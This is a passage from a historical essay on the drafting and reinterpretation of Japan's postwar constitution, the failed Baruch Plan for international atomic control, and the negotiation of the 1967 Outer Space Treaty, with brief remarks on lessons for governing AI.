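The most disputed change concerns Article 9. In its first paragraph, the Japanese people renounce war and the threat or use of force "as means of settling international disputes". The second paragraph bans "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential" and denies the state the right of belligerency. Charles Kades, the lawyer who led the steering committee, had already removed MacArthur's phrase about Japan's own security because he thought it unrealistic to deny a country the right to defend itself. Ashida's subcommittee then added "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" to the start of the second paragraph. A reader could now take the ban to cover only forces meant for settling disputes, which would leave Japan free to keep an army for self-defence.

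Ashida later said this had been his purpose, but the subcommittee's minutes, which the Diet released in 1995, do not show him telling his colleagues this. The Chinese delegation to the Far Eastern Commission saw the possibility on 21 September. The commission already wanted a rule that all ministers be civilians, but in August the Japanese government had persuaded MacArthur's headquarters to leave it out by arguing that a country with no armed forces did not need it. According to the National Diet Library, the commission now insisted on the rule, and the House of Peers added it to Article 66. Japanese had no suitable word for "civilian", so a subcommittee invented one, *bunmin*.

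The other Allies therefore no longer controlled the draft, though they kept some influence over it. The House of Representatives gave final approval on 7 October by 342 votes to 5, according to Nuremberg Media's *Japans House of Representatives Adopts Post War Constitution* (2021), and the emperor promulgated the constitution on 3 November.

The Far Eastern Commission also gave Japan a chance to reconsider the constitution. Its members unanimously decided in *Provisions for the Review of a New Japanese Constitution* (1946) that the Diet should review it between one and two years after it took effect, and that the commission might require a referendum. Australia wanted to announce the review at once. The American delegate resisted, partly because MacArthur did not want to discredit the constitution in Japanese eyes just as the Diet was adopting it. The public learned of the review in 1947,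 but Yoshida's government did not want to reopen the text, and the review period ended in 1949 without a referendum or an amendment.

### The return of the armed forces

Article 9 had been in force for three years when the Korean War began in June 1950. Two weeks later MacArthur, who had insisted on the article's ban on armed forces, became the first to get round it. He told the Japanese government to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men to replace the American troops he was sending to Korea. Yoshida's cabinet set it up by decree, without a vote in the Diet. The government reorganised it in 1952, and in 1954 it became the Self-Defense Forces, which now have more than 200,000 members.

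West Germany amended its constitution to put its new army under parliamentary control. Japan could not easily add rules for an army to a constitution that banned one, so it relied on ordinary laws. The requirement that ministers be civilians, which Yoshida's government had thought meaningless, was one of the few constitutional provisions that applied to the new forces.

Japanese governments argue that Article 9 preserves the country's right of self-defence, and that the minimum force necessary for this is not "war potential". They have not relied on Ashida's wording. Who gets to decide whether this argument is right matters more here than whether it is. The Supreme Court can strike down laws, but it has never ruled on whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional. A district court found in 1973 that they were not, but higher courts overturned the decision.

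In practice the main interpreter has been the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office. *Interpretation of the Pacifist Article of the Constitution* (Yamamoto 2016) examines the bureau's role. For decades the bureau held that Japan could fight to defend itself but could not use force to defend an ally (collective self-defence). In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe broke with custom by appointing as the bureau's head a diplomat who favoured changing this interpretation. The cabinet adopted a new interpretation in July 2014, and the Diet passed laws to implement it in September 2015. Japan may now use force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's own survival, if there is no other suitable means and it uses no more force than necessary.

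Three constitutional scholars, including one invited by Abe's party, had told a Diet commission in June 2015 that the bills were unconstitutional. Many of their colleagues spoke of a crisis of constitutionalism, a description that Yamamoto criticises.

The text of Article 9 has not changed, but it has been a much weaker check. It restrained governments for a long time. Japan sent no combat troops to Vietnam or to the Gulf War of 1991, and even the 2015 laws allow less military action than most countries allow themselves. But this restraint depended on voters, opposition parties and the bureau's lawyers, who could all appeal to the text. None of them could stop a prime minister who had a majority in the Diet and could choose the bureau's head.

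### Eighty years without an amendment

Under Article 96, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all members of each chamber of the Diet and then a majority in a referendum. The Diet did not pass a law on how to hold such a referendum until 2007. Japan has never amended its constitution, whereas Germany, which needs no referendum, has done so often.

The difficulty of amending the constitution probably encouraged reinterpretation. In early 2013 Abe proposed lowering the threshold in Article 96 to a simple majority. He dropped the idea after strong criticism, including from people who wanted to revise Article 9, and turned to the Legislation Bureau that summer. Making a rule hard to amend can therefore protect its wording while giving governments a reason to reinterpret it, especially if no court will stop them.

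Revision is now closer than it has been for years. Sakaiya (2026) explains in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won two-thirds of the lower house on its own in February 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants an amendment proposal to be "in sight" by the party's convention in February 2027. But the LDP and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, lack even a simple majority in the upper house, and the next election there is not due until 2028.

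They also disagree about what to propose, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The LDP would keep Article 9 and add a clause mentioning the Self-Defense Forces. The Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on war potential and establish a national defence force. Discussion has gone a little further on an emergency clause, which could extend lawmakers' terms or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. The parties have exchanged views on a draft outline, but the LDP has not moved to set up a committee to write the amendment.

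The second chamber that Matsumoto obtained in 1946 is now the main obstacle to amending the constitution. If Japan had adopted the single chamber in the American draft, the LDP could have used its two-thirds majority to send an amendment to a referendum without other parties' support.

Rules outside the constitution are much easier to change. Japan's decades-old ban on exporting lethal weapons was only a government policy, and the government lifted it in April 2026. In a poll reported in Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026), 53% of respondents wanted to keep the ban or have the government reconsider, but no minority had the power to block the change.

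### Was the constitution imposed?

Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026) reports that Takaichi says the time has come for the Japanese people to initiate a revision themselves. Her call reflects a long-standing conservative complaint that a constitution written by foreign soldiers lacks legitimacy. The record supports much of this complaint. Whitney threatened the cabinet, occupation censors kept newspapers from mentioning who had written the draft, and there was no referendum. Yoshida wrote privately to his father-in-law that the constitution was imperfect but that there was no alternative in the circumstances.

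Some of the constitution's ideas came from Japanese sources. In December 1945 a private group of Japanese scholars and writers published a draft that gave sovereignty to the people and left the emperor only ceremonial duties. In January Milo Rowell, who would soon sit on the steering committee, judged it democratic and acceptable in *Comments on Constitutional Revision proposed by Private Group* (1946). One of the group's members, the Socialist Tatsuo Morito, later helped to add the right to a minimum standard of living. MacArthur credited the renunciation of war to Kijuro Shidehara, then prime minister. Historians disagree about this, and Matsumoto's attempt to move the clause to the preamble suggests that the cabinet as a whole had not asked for it.

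The Americans clearly imposed the draft on the cabinet, but it is less clear that they imposed it on the public. Whitney's threat to take the draft to the people would have been empty if the ministers had been sure that voters would side with them. In May 1946 Mainichi Shimbun surveyed 2,000 people and found that 85% approved of the emperor's new role and 70% thought the renunciation of war necessary. But the survey covered only the educated classes, who had read about the draft in a censored press.

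The lack of amendments is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because just over a third of either chamber can block one. But after the upper-house election of 2016, parties open to revision held two-thirds of both chambers and still proposed no amendment. They could not agree on what to change, and they had reason to fear losing a referendum. Sakaiya finds that voters today broadly support stronger defences without sharing the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending.

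Officials in Washington feared that the Japanese would not support a constitution they knew had been imposed on them. Its origins have been public knowledge since the 1950s. On 3 November 2026, its eightieth anniversary, about 14,000 people gathered outside the Diet to defend it.

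## The failed Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1944 to 1949

On 14 June 1946, the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had. Some scientists and officials had wanted to discuss control of the bomb with the Soviet Union much earlier, before the United States had one or at least before it started using it as a bargaining tool.

### Attempts to start early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British and American project to build the bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to talk to the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reproduces parts of the memoranda he wrote at the time. He thought the first conversation need not give away any secrets, because the allies could ask each other what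 they would do if physics made such a weapon possible. But an actual agreement would have required every large industrial or military project to be open to inspection.

In March 1945 Bohr warned that if the Americans delayed the offer until their work was far advanced, it might look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

Roosevelt and Churchill had already turned Bohr down. Their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) rejected the idea of telling the world about the project and ordered enquiries to make sure that he was not leaking information to the Russians. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, complained in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt seemed to have negotiated postwar atomic policy with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied it. The secrecy also hid less than the two leaders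 supposed, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies were reporting on the project to Moscow.

Five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Franck and Hughes, tried again. *The Franck Report* (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had chosen not to use the weapon and would renounce it if others accepted supervision. The scientists expected that, without an agreement, an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration. For people who thought control was hopeless, they argued that not revealing the bomb would lengthen the American lead by leaving other countries unsure whether it worked.

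James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but did not meet him. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides lied to Franck. On 16 June a panel of senior scientists told the government that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

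In July Stimson had suggested delaying any deal until the Soviet Union gave its citizens more freedom. By September he had decided that this demand would only cause resentment. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) recommended a direct offer to Moscow after talks with Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock up the bombs it had if all three agreed never to use one without common consent. Stimson feared that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would drive the Soviet Union to build its own. He particularly advised against starting with a large conference, which he thought the Soviets would not take seriously.

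Stimson defended the proposal in cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office. Some colleagues thought he wanted to hand the bomb to the Soviet Union, and the agreement he proposed had no safeguards or punishments, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about later technologies such as AI. Truman took the matter to the United Nations instead, and in January 1946 the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission. Stalin had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables.

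### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to prepare an American position. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, taught the others about atomic energy and wrote most of the text. The consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in seven weeks. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

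Acheson's committee agreed that an agency with only police powers, sending inspectors to enforce a ban on atomic weapons, offered little hope of security. Atomic power requires many of the same materials and plants as bombs, so inspectors would have to find every plant and then work out what its owners intended to do with it.

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into material usable in bombs, and do its own research on explosives. Countries could run safer reactors under licence. This would make inspection much easier because, as Williams (2005) explains in *The Quick and the Dead*, a government with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority's own research would also make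 it more likely to recognise a new route to a bomb.

It would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would end up far ahead. The aim was to make the agreement self-enforcing, or at least to keep any single breach from being decisive.

The design had a technical weakness. The consultants hoped to supply reactors with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope that would make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a skilled country could reverse the process with enough effort, and other scientists soon objected, correctly, that the idea was impractical.

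The American proposals were vague about when the United States would disarm. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs when the proposed international authority began work, and left the date to a later decision. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that sharing knowledge would end the American monopoly sooner, but argued that the monopoly was bound to end anyway.

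### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch, then 75, refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. It also proposed barring the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect a violator.

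Baruch wanted speed because the plan's own design could shorten the time a country needed to make a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized one of the authority's plants on its territory might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading plants around the world would stop any country from getting far ahead, but it would also give more countries a quick way to make a bomb.

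Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a control system was working and penalties were in place. The earlier report had allowed for late disarmament, but Baruch made the condition explicit. A US Energy Department history, OSTI's *international control*, treats enforcement as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe give more weight to the order of the stages. Baruch wanted the authority to begin with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources while the United States still had all its bombs. The United States could then abandon the plan after learning a good deal about Soviet resources and giving up little.

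The argument over the veto took up much of the negotiation, although it probably mattered less than the order of disarmament. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop them. But Baruch had told the public that the point was essential, so it was hard for him to drop. The Soviet Union had reason to insist on the veto because the United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations. One Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

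### Disarm first or inspect first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons, and the United States, the only country that had any, would have to destroy its stock within three months of the ban taking effect.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
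| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violations | Left open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |
| When American bombs go | At a late stage, date undecided | After control is working | Within three months |

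Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some, and Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to show foreigners its mines and plants while the Americans could still bomb them. The Soviet Union had reason to fear such an attack. Several American generals and writers wanted to attack its programme before it succeeded, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants.

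In July 1946, Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium deposits. He said the United States was asking the Soviets to reveal both before it decided whether to continue negotiating. Truman dismissed Wallace in September after he publicly criticised the government's Soviet policy.

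Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting could have saved the plan. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. Dividing the plan into stages did not remove the danger, because the two governments still had to agree on who would take the first risk.

They also disagreed about who would gain from waiting. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Baruch came to think that the United States could insist on its own terms because, in words that Williams quotes, "we've got it and they haven't". Stalin thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. By mid-1946 the two sides resembled the overconfident rivals in Forethought's example, who cannot agree on a split.

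### From Bikini to the Soviet test

On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded another under water on 25 July. Rivalry between the American armed services was a major reason for the tests, since the navy wanted to show that ships could survive in an atomic war. But *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that the first explosion had destroyed confidence in American talk of disarmament. On 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

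The United States was also still manufacturing bombs, as its plan allowed. The Soviet Union was calling for an immediate ban while working as fast as it could to build a bomb of its own. Both governments could justify this as insurance in case negotiations failed, though each could see the other doing it.

By the autumn, Soviet diplomats worried that they seemed to oppose verification, and Skobeltsyn told his superiors so on 12 October. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. It is unclear from the cables the Wilson Center describes whether this was a real concession. Molotov raised it because the Americans were winning the public argument, and the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

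On 30 December the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Five days earlier, Soviet physicists in Moscow had started their first reactor.

Talks continued for two and a half years. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of atomic plants but still refused international ownership. Even Oppenheimer had given up by then and asked Baruch's successor to pull the United States out of the negotiations. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August.

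### Could another offer have worked?

Some historians think the Americans made an offer they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. The best evidence for this view is how Baruch negotiated. Within days of Gromyko's speech, his delegation was anonymously telling reporters that the United States could not accept the Soviet plan. Baruch and his advisers also preferred no agreement to further concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

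However, the Americans could have expected a refusal without wanting one. Most of the plan came from Lilienthal's consultants, who believed it could work, and the Americans didn't need to offer international ownership of their factories just to embarrass Moscow. On this second reading, they made a sincere offer but handled it badly. Baruch chose friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers and spent months arguing about a veto that his critics thought irrelevant. Oppenheimer also blamed the government for working through the United Nations instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, as Stimson had advised in September 1945.

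Others think Stalin would have rejected any terms. He had ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and he did not want foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one, so American behaviour may still have mattered.

The strongest explanation for the plan's failure in 1946 is that Stalin was to blame, though historians have much less evidence about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. A better American offer would probably have failed too, but it might have shown whether Stalin would accept any terms, which the United States never learned.

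It is unclear what would have happened if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice. In 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were allies, the bombing of Hiroshima was still a year away, and Stalin had not yet committed enormous resources to a bomb. But Bohr's solution was openness, and Stalin ran one of the most secretive states in the world. Bohr was right that an offer would look more like coercion as time passed, but Stalin might have rejected even an early one.

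### Support, secrecy, public opinion and experts

Zaidi and Dafoe find that a frightening new technology can win official support for radical proposals, but that much of this support is weak or cynical. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States was officially proposing that an international body run part of its industry. Yet Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy away from Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office, as Stimson was, because they can take political risks. But Stimson was gone before anyone could act on his advice.

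Public opinion helped put international control on the agenda and then made it harder to achieve. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to the principle in late 1945, before his diplomats had asked for anything in return. But in polls that September, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Many people wanted international control without the disclosures it would require, and support for cooperation fell when newspapers reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets.

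On secrecy, the most damaging example concerns how long the monopoly would last.

| Forecaster | Date | Time for another country to catch up or build a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and his colleague James Conant | September 1944 | Within four years |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years |
| Stimson | September 1945 | Four to twenty years |
| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years |
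| Soviet test | August 1949 | Four years after Hiroshima |

Groves was so confident partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's best uranium. Few people knew this, so few could question it, and many assumed that his forecast was the best because he knew the most secrets. This secrecy helped him win the argument, even though his critics could see from public facts why he might be wrong. Franck and colleagues had already written that a country covering a fifth of the world's land would probably find uranium of its own.

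Secrecy also kept American leaders from knowing what they were being asked to give up. A January 1946 war plan assumed the air force would have 196 atomic bombs. The country had about seven at the end of that year, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. The atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. American planners lacked bombs, targets and bases, and they expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe if war came.

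Scientists made the better forecasts and supplied most of the ideas in the American plan, which supports the claim that technical experts matter. They also made its worst technical mistake, denaturing, which Baruch played down in his speech. They had less influence over ordinary politics. The spy scandal and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared, and after one unhappy meeting Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to learn how politics works and find allies early. That seems sensible, but it would not have given the scientists influence over Stalin.

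### The weaker controls that followed

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful atomic technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still inspects nuclear plants but does not own the world's uranium or run the world's enrichment plants. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found too much uranium for anyone to control it all. The IAEA's inspections are closer to what the Soviet Union offered in June 1947 than to what Oppenheimer designed.

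The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided its members into two groups. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea joined and then withdrew. Assistance meant for peaceful uses sometimes helped countries build weapons, as when India made its first bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

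This division supports part of the argument for acting early. Most governments that accepted a ban did so before they had a bomb, while those that already had one exempted themselves. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

Despite the failure of 1946, the superpowers agreed from the 1960s onward to restrict nuclear tests, weapons in space and eventually the size of their arsenals. Agreement had become easier because satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling let each side watch the other without sending inspectors, and because the Soviet Union now had enough weapons to bargain as an equal. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have been easier to find in 1946 if the two sides had been equal then. In this case, some limits on nuclear weapons became possible only after both rivals had them.

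Treaties to limit nuclear weapons came late and at great risk. The world had fewer than ten atomic bombs when the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the Baruch Plan, and well over 50,000 at the height of the Cold War. None of the treaties revived the plan's aim of a world in which no government had the bomb.

Late control was possible partly because more nuclear weapons add little to a country's power once it has enough to survive an attack and strike back. Each side could then give up some warheads without losing that ability. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being worth having, so rivals who missed an early agreement on AI might not get a second chance.

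## The Outer Space Treaty of 1967

Most of the Outer Space Treaty's rules, unlike the later limits on nuclear arsenals, covered things that neither superpower had done, such as putting bombs in orbit or building bases on the Moon. Governments discussed the subject for nearly ten years and then wrote the final text in about seven months.

### From Sputnik to the resolutions of 1963

Western governments made their first proposal in August 1957, before anyone had reached orbit. They suggested an inspection system for space as part of a plan for partial disarmament, according to *Outer Space Treaty*, a State Department account republished by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union was testing its first intercontinental missile and about to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. It did not accept the proposal, since it had little reason to let inspectors in just as it was taking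 the lead.

After Sputnik's launch in October 1957, lawyers disagreed about whether to write rules at once. Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, finds that many of them were thinking of the atomic bomb and feared that rivalry in space would soon become irreversible. Others wanted to know more first. The US Navy's chief lawyer had compared writing space law to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, had another reason to wait. No country had objected when Sputnik crossed its territory, so a right to fly satellites over other countries was already forming, and he thought rushing to write rules would cause conflict.

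In September 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed applying the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. Under his plan, countries would not claim territory or conduct warlike activities on the Moon or planets, and they would keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. The United Nations would verify every launch. The Soviet Union would agree to restrict space to peaceful uses only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles, and the Western powers refused. The two sides agreed more easily about territory. In December 1961 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution, first proposed by the United States, that space and celestial bodies were free for all to explore and that no country could appropriate them.

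The deadlock over weapons ended in 1963. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August, the Soviet Union stopped linking space to American bases, and Andrei Gromyko, now foreign minister, told the General Assembly he wanted an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The American response was cautious. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk ruled out a treaty for the time being and that President John Kennedy preferred a General Assembly resolution because it would avoid problems with Congress.

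The American military did not want inspection and had hoped to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit. Rusk answered that everyone would take "weapons of mass destruction" to include all nuclear weapons, and the United States had better stay out of the arrangement if it meant anything else. The general representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Rusk described the resolution as "starting at the bottom of the ladder" of obligations.

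The General Assembly adopted it nine days later, on 17 October. In December the Assembly adopted a second resolution, which set out broader principles on territory, liability for accidents and help for astronauts. Neither resolution was binding, so each government could see how the other behaved before committing itself further.

### From proposal to treaty, 1966 to 1967

In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American probe followed in June. Officials in Washington worried that people might land on the Moon before governments had formally agreed not to claim territory. Johnson (1966), in *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty Governing Exploration of Celestial Bodies*, called for action "now".

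| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 1966 | President Lyndon Johnson proposes a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
| 30 May | Gromyko proposes one based on similar principles |
| 16 June | Both governments submit drafts |
| 12 July to 4 August | A UN legal subcommittee negotiates in Geneva |
| September | The talks resume in New York |
| 8 December | Johnson announces agreement on the text |
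| 19 December | The General Assembly endorses the treaty unanimously |
| 27 January 1967 | Sixty countries sign in Washington |
| 25 April | The US Senate consents by 88 votes to 0 |
| 10 October | The treaty enters into force |

Much of the treaty's text already existed when the talks began. Dembling (1997), a member of the American delegation, recalls in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that both drafts drew on the 1963 principles and the Antarctic Treaty, and that the subcommittee had already held four sessions on related subjects. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, later said that the two sides were in 80% agreement at the start.

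The negotiators also saved time by leaving things out. They wrote short articles on liability and the rescue of astronauts, and left the details to later treaties. The American draft in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966) would have let any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. The Soviet draft also had an article on disputes. The two governments had failed to agree on this subject before, so neither insisted on it, and the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes.

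The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope, which did not interfere with its plans. Access to bases on the Moon was harder to settle. The Americans wanted every base open to visitors at all times, whereas the Soviet delegation wanted visits to be reciprocal and only by arrangement.

The Soviet Union also demanded that any country hosting a foreign satellite-tracking station offer the same facilities to every other party to the treaty. Gromyko feared that America's friends would shut out Soviet engineers. Several countries that hosted American stations objected, and Rusk warned Gromyko in September that the superpowers might end up as the treaty's only signatories. The Soviet Union dropped the demand, and the United States agreed that visits to bases would be reciprocal and require advance notice.

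Rusk wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War. They were making much less progress on limiting weapons they already had. ACDA (2025), an internal history of the US arms control agency from the 1960s, recounts that in 1965 American officials could not agree even among themselves on a proposal to ban underground nuclear tests. The Joint Chiefs doubted that the United States could detect small explosions and were not sure they wanted a complete ban anyway.

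### What the superpowers gave up

Article II forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. Each superpower gave up the chance to claim the Moon if it got there first, though neither seems to have much wanted to claim it. A Soviet probe had carried national emblems to the Moon in 1959, but the Soviet government did not claim any territory. Dembling says the article caused little debate.

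*Bombs in orbit.* Article IV bans placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space. Some American air force officers had wanted to put such weapons in orbit, but by 1963 the government had decided it could do without them as long as the Soviet Union did too. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63, July 15* (1963) found no direct evidence that the Soviet Union planned to orbit them, but judged that it could launch one or a few. Missiles on the ground or in submarines were cheaper and more accurate than weapons in orbit.

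The treaty has no provision for inspecting satellites in orbit. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defense secretary, admitted to senators that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons into orbit without the United States knowing. He argued that so few would not be a serious threat.

Article IV also bans military bases, fortifications, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It allows military personnel and equipment for peaceful purposes, an exception the US and Soviet governments needed because many of their astronauts were military officers. By 1966 neither government was planning to fight on the Moon.

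Under Article XII, parties can visit one another's bases on celestial bodies, though no country has built one yet. The right to visit is the closest thing in the treaty to a check, because it lets outsiders see what a country is doing.

*Private companies.* Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. In 1962 the Soviet Union had proposed reserving space for governments alone. The United States refused, since American companies were already developing communications satellites. The compromise, which first appeared in the resolution of December 1963, allowed companies into space but held their governments responsible for them. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to this while almost no company could launch anything.

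Article VI matters much more now that companies launch most satellites. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, wrongly says that the treaty does not mention private actors. Article VI covers "non-governmental entities", but it leaves supervision to each company's own government, which may want the company to succeed.

Any party can leave the treaty on a year's notice, and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it.

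### Why both sides agreed

One explanation is that neither superpower knew which would reach the Moon first. Delegates at Geneva expected both to land people there and wanted rules in place beforehand. *The Rule Of Law In Space*, a newspaper editorial from May 1966, described the American proposal as a ban on claims "regardless of who may get there first". An essay in The Space Review argues that each government had begun to fear losing the race, but it attributes the Soviet decision to Nikita Khrushchev, who had fallen from power in October 1964.

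The veil of uncertainty only partly explains the agreement. The two governments first accepted the rule against territorial claims in December 1961, when the Soviet Union was clearly ahead and had put the first person in orbit. They accepted it again in 1966, when the American programme had probably overtaken the Soviet one. The leading country accepted the rule both times, so it probably had little to lose by doing so. The United States also kept to the rule after winning the race to the Moon. Congress passed a law in 1969 stating that the flags American astronauts planted were not a claim to territory. The United States had no strong reason to break the agreement, because nobody had found anything on the Moon worth the cost of bringing it home.

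Sceptics say much the same about orbital bombs. Buono quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. Many scholars think the superpowers would never have signed it if they had been able to build useful space weapons. Buono gives more weight to the ideas of scientists, lawyers and writers who had argued for decades that people should keep war and conquest out of space. American records from 1963 mostly support the sceptics on nuclear weapons, since officials were giving up weapons they had already decided not to build.

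Even so, a promise not to build a bad weapon can be useful. Each side might have put bombs in orbit in case the other did, and the ban gave them less reason to do so. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that world opinion would put some pressure on a country thinking of breaking the treaty.

Reconnaissance satellites had been a more serious obstacle. In a May 1962 memorandum that FAS reproduces, Kennedy ordered a review to make sure that talks on space would not restrict them. The Soviet Union objected to American spying from orbit until it had spy satellites of its own. By October 1963 Rusk thought the Soviets were tacitly accepting such satellites. The treaty does not mention them, so both sides could keep using them.

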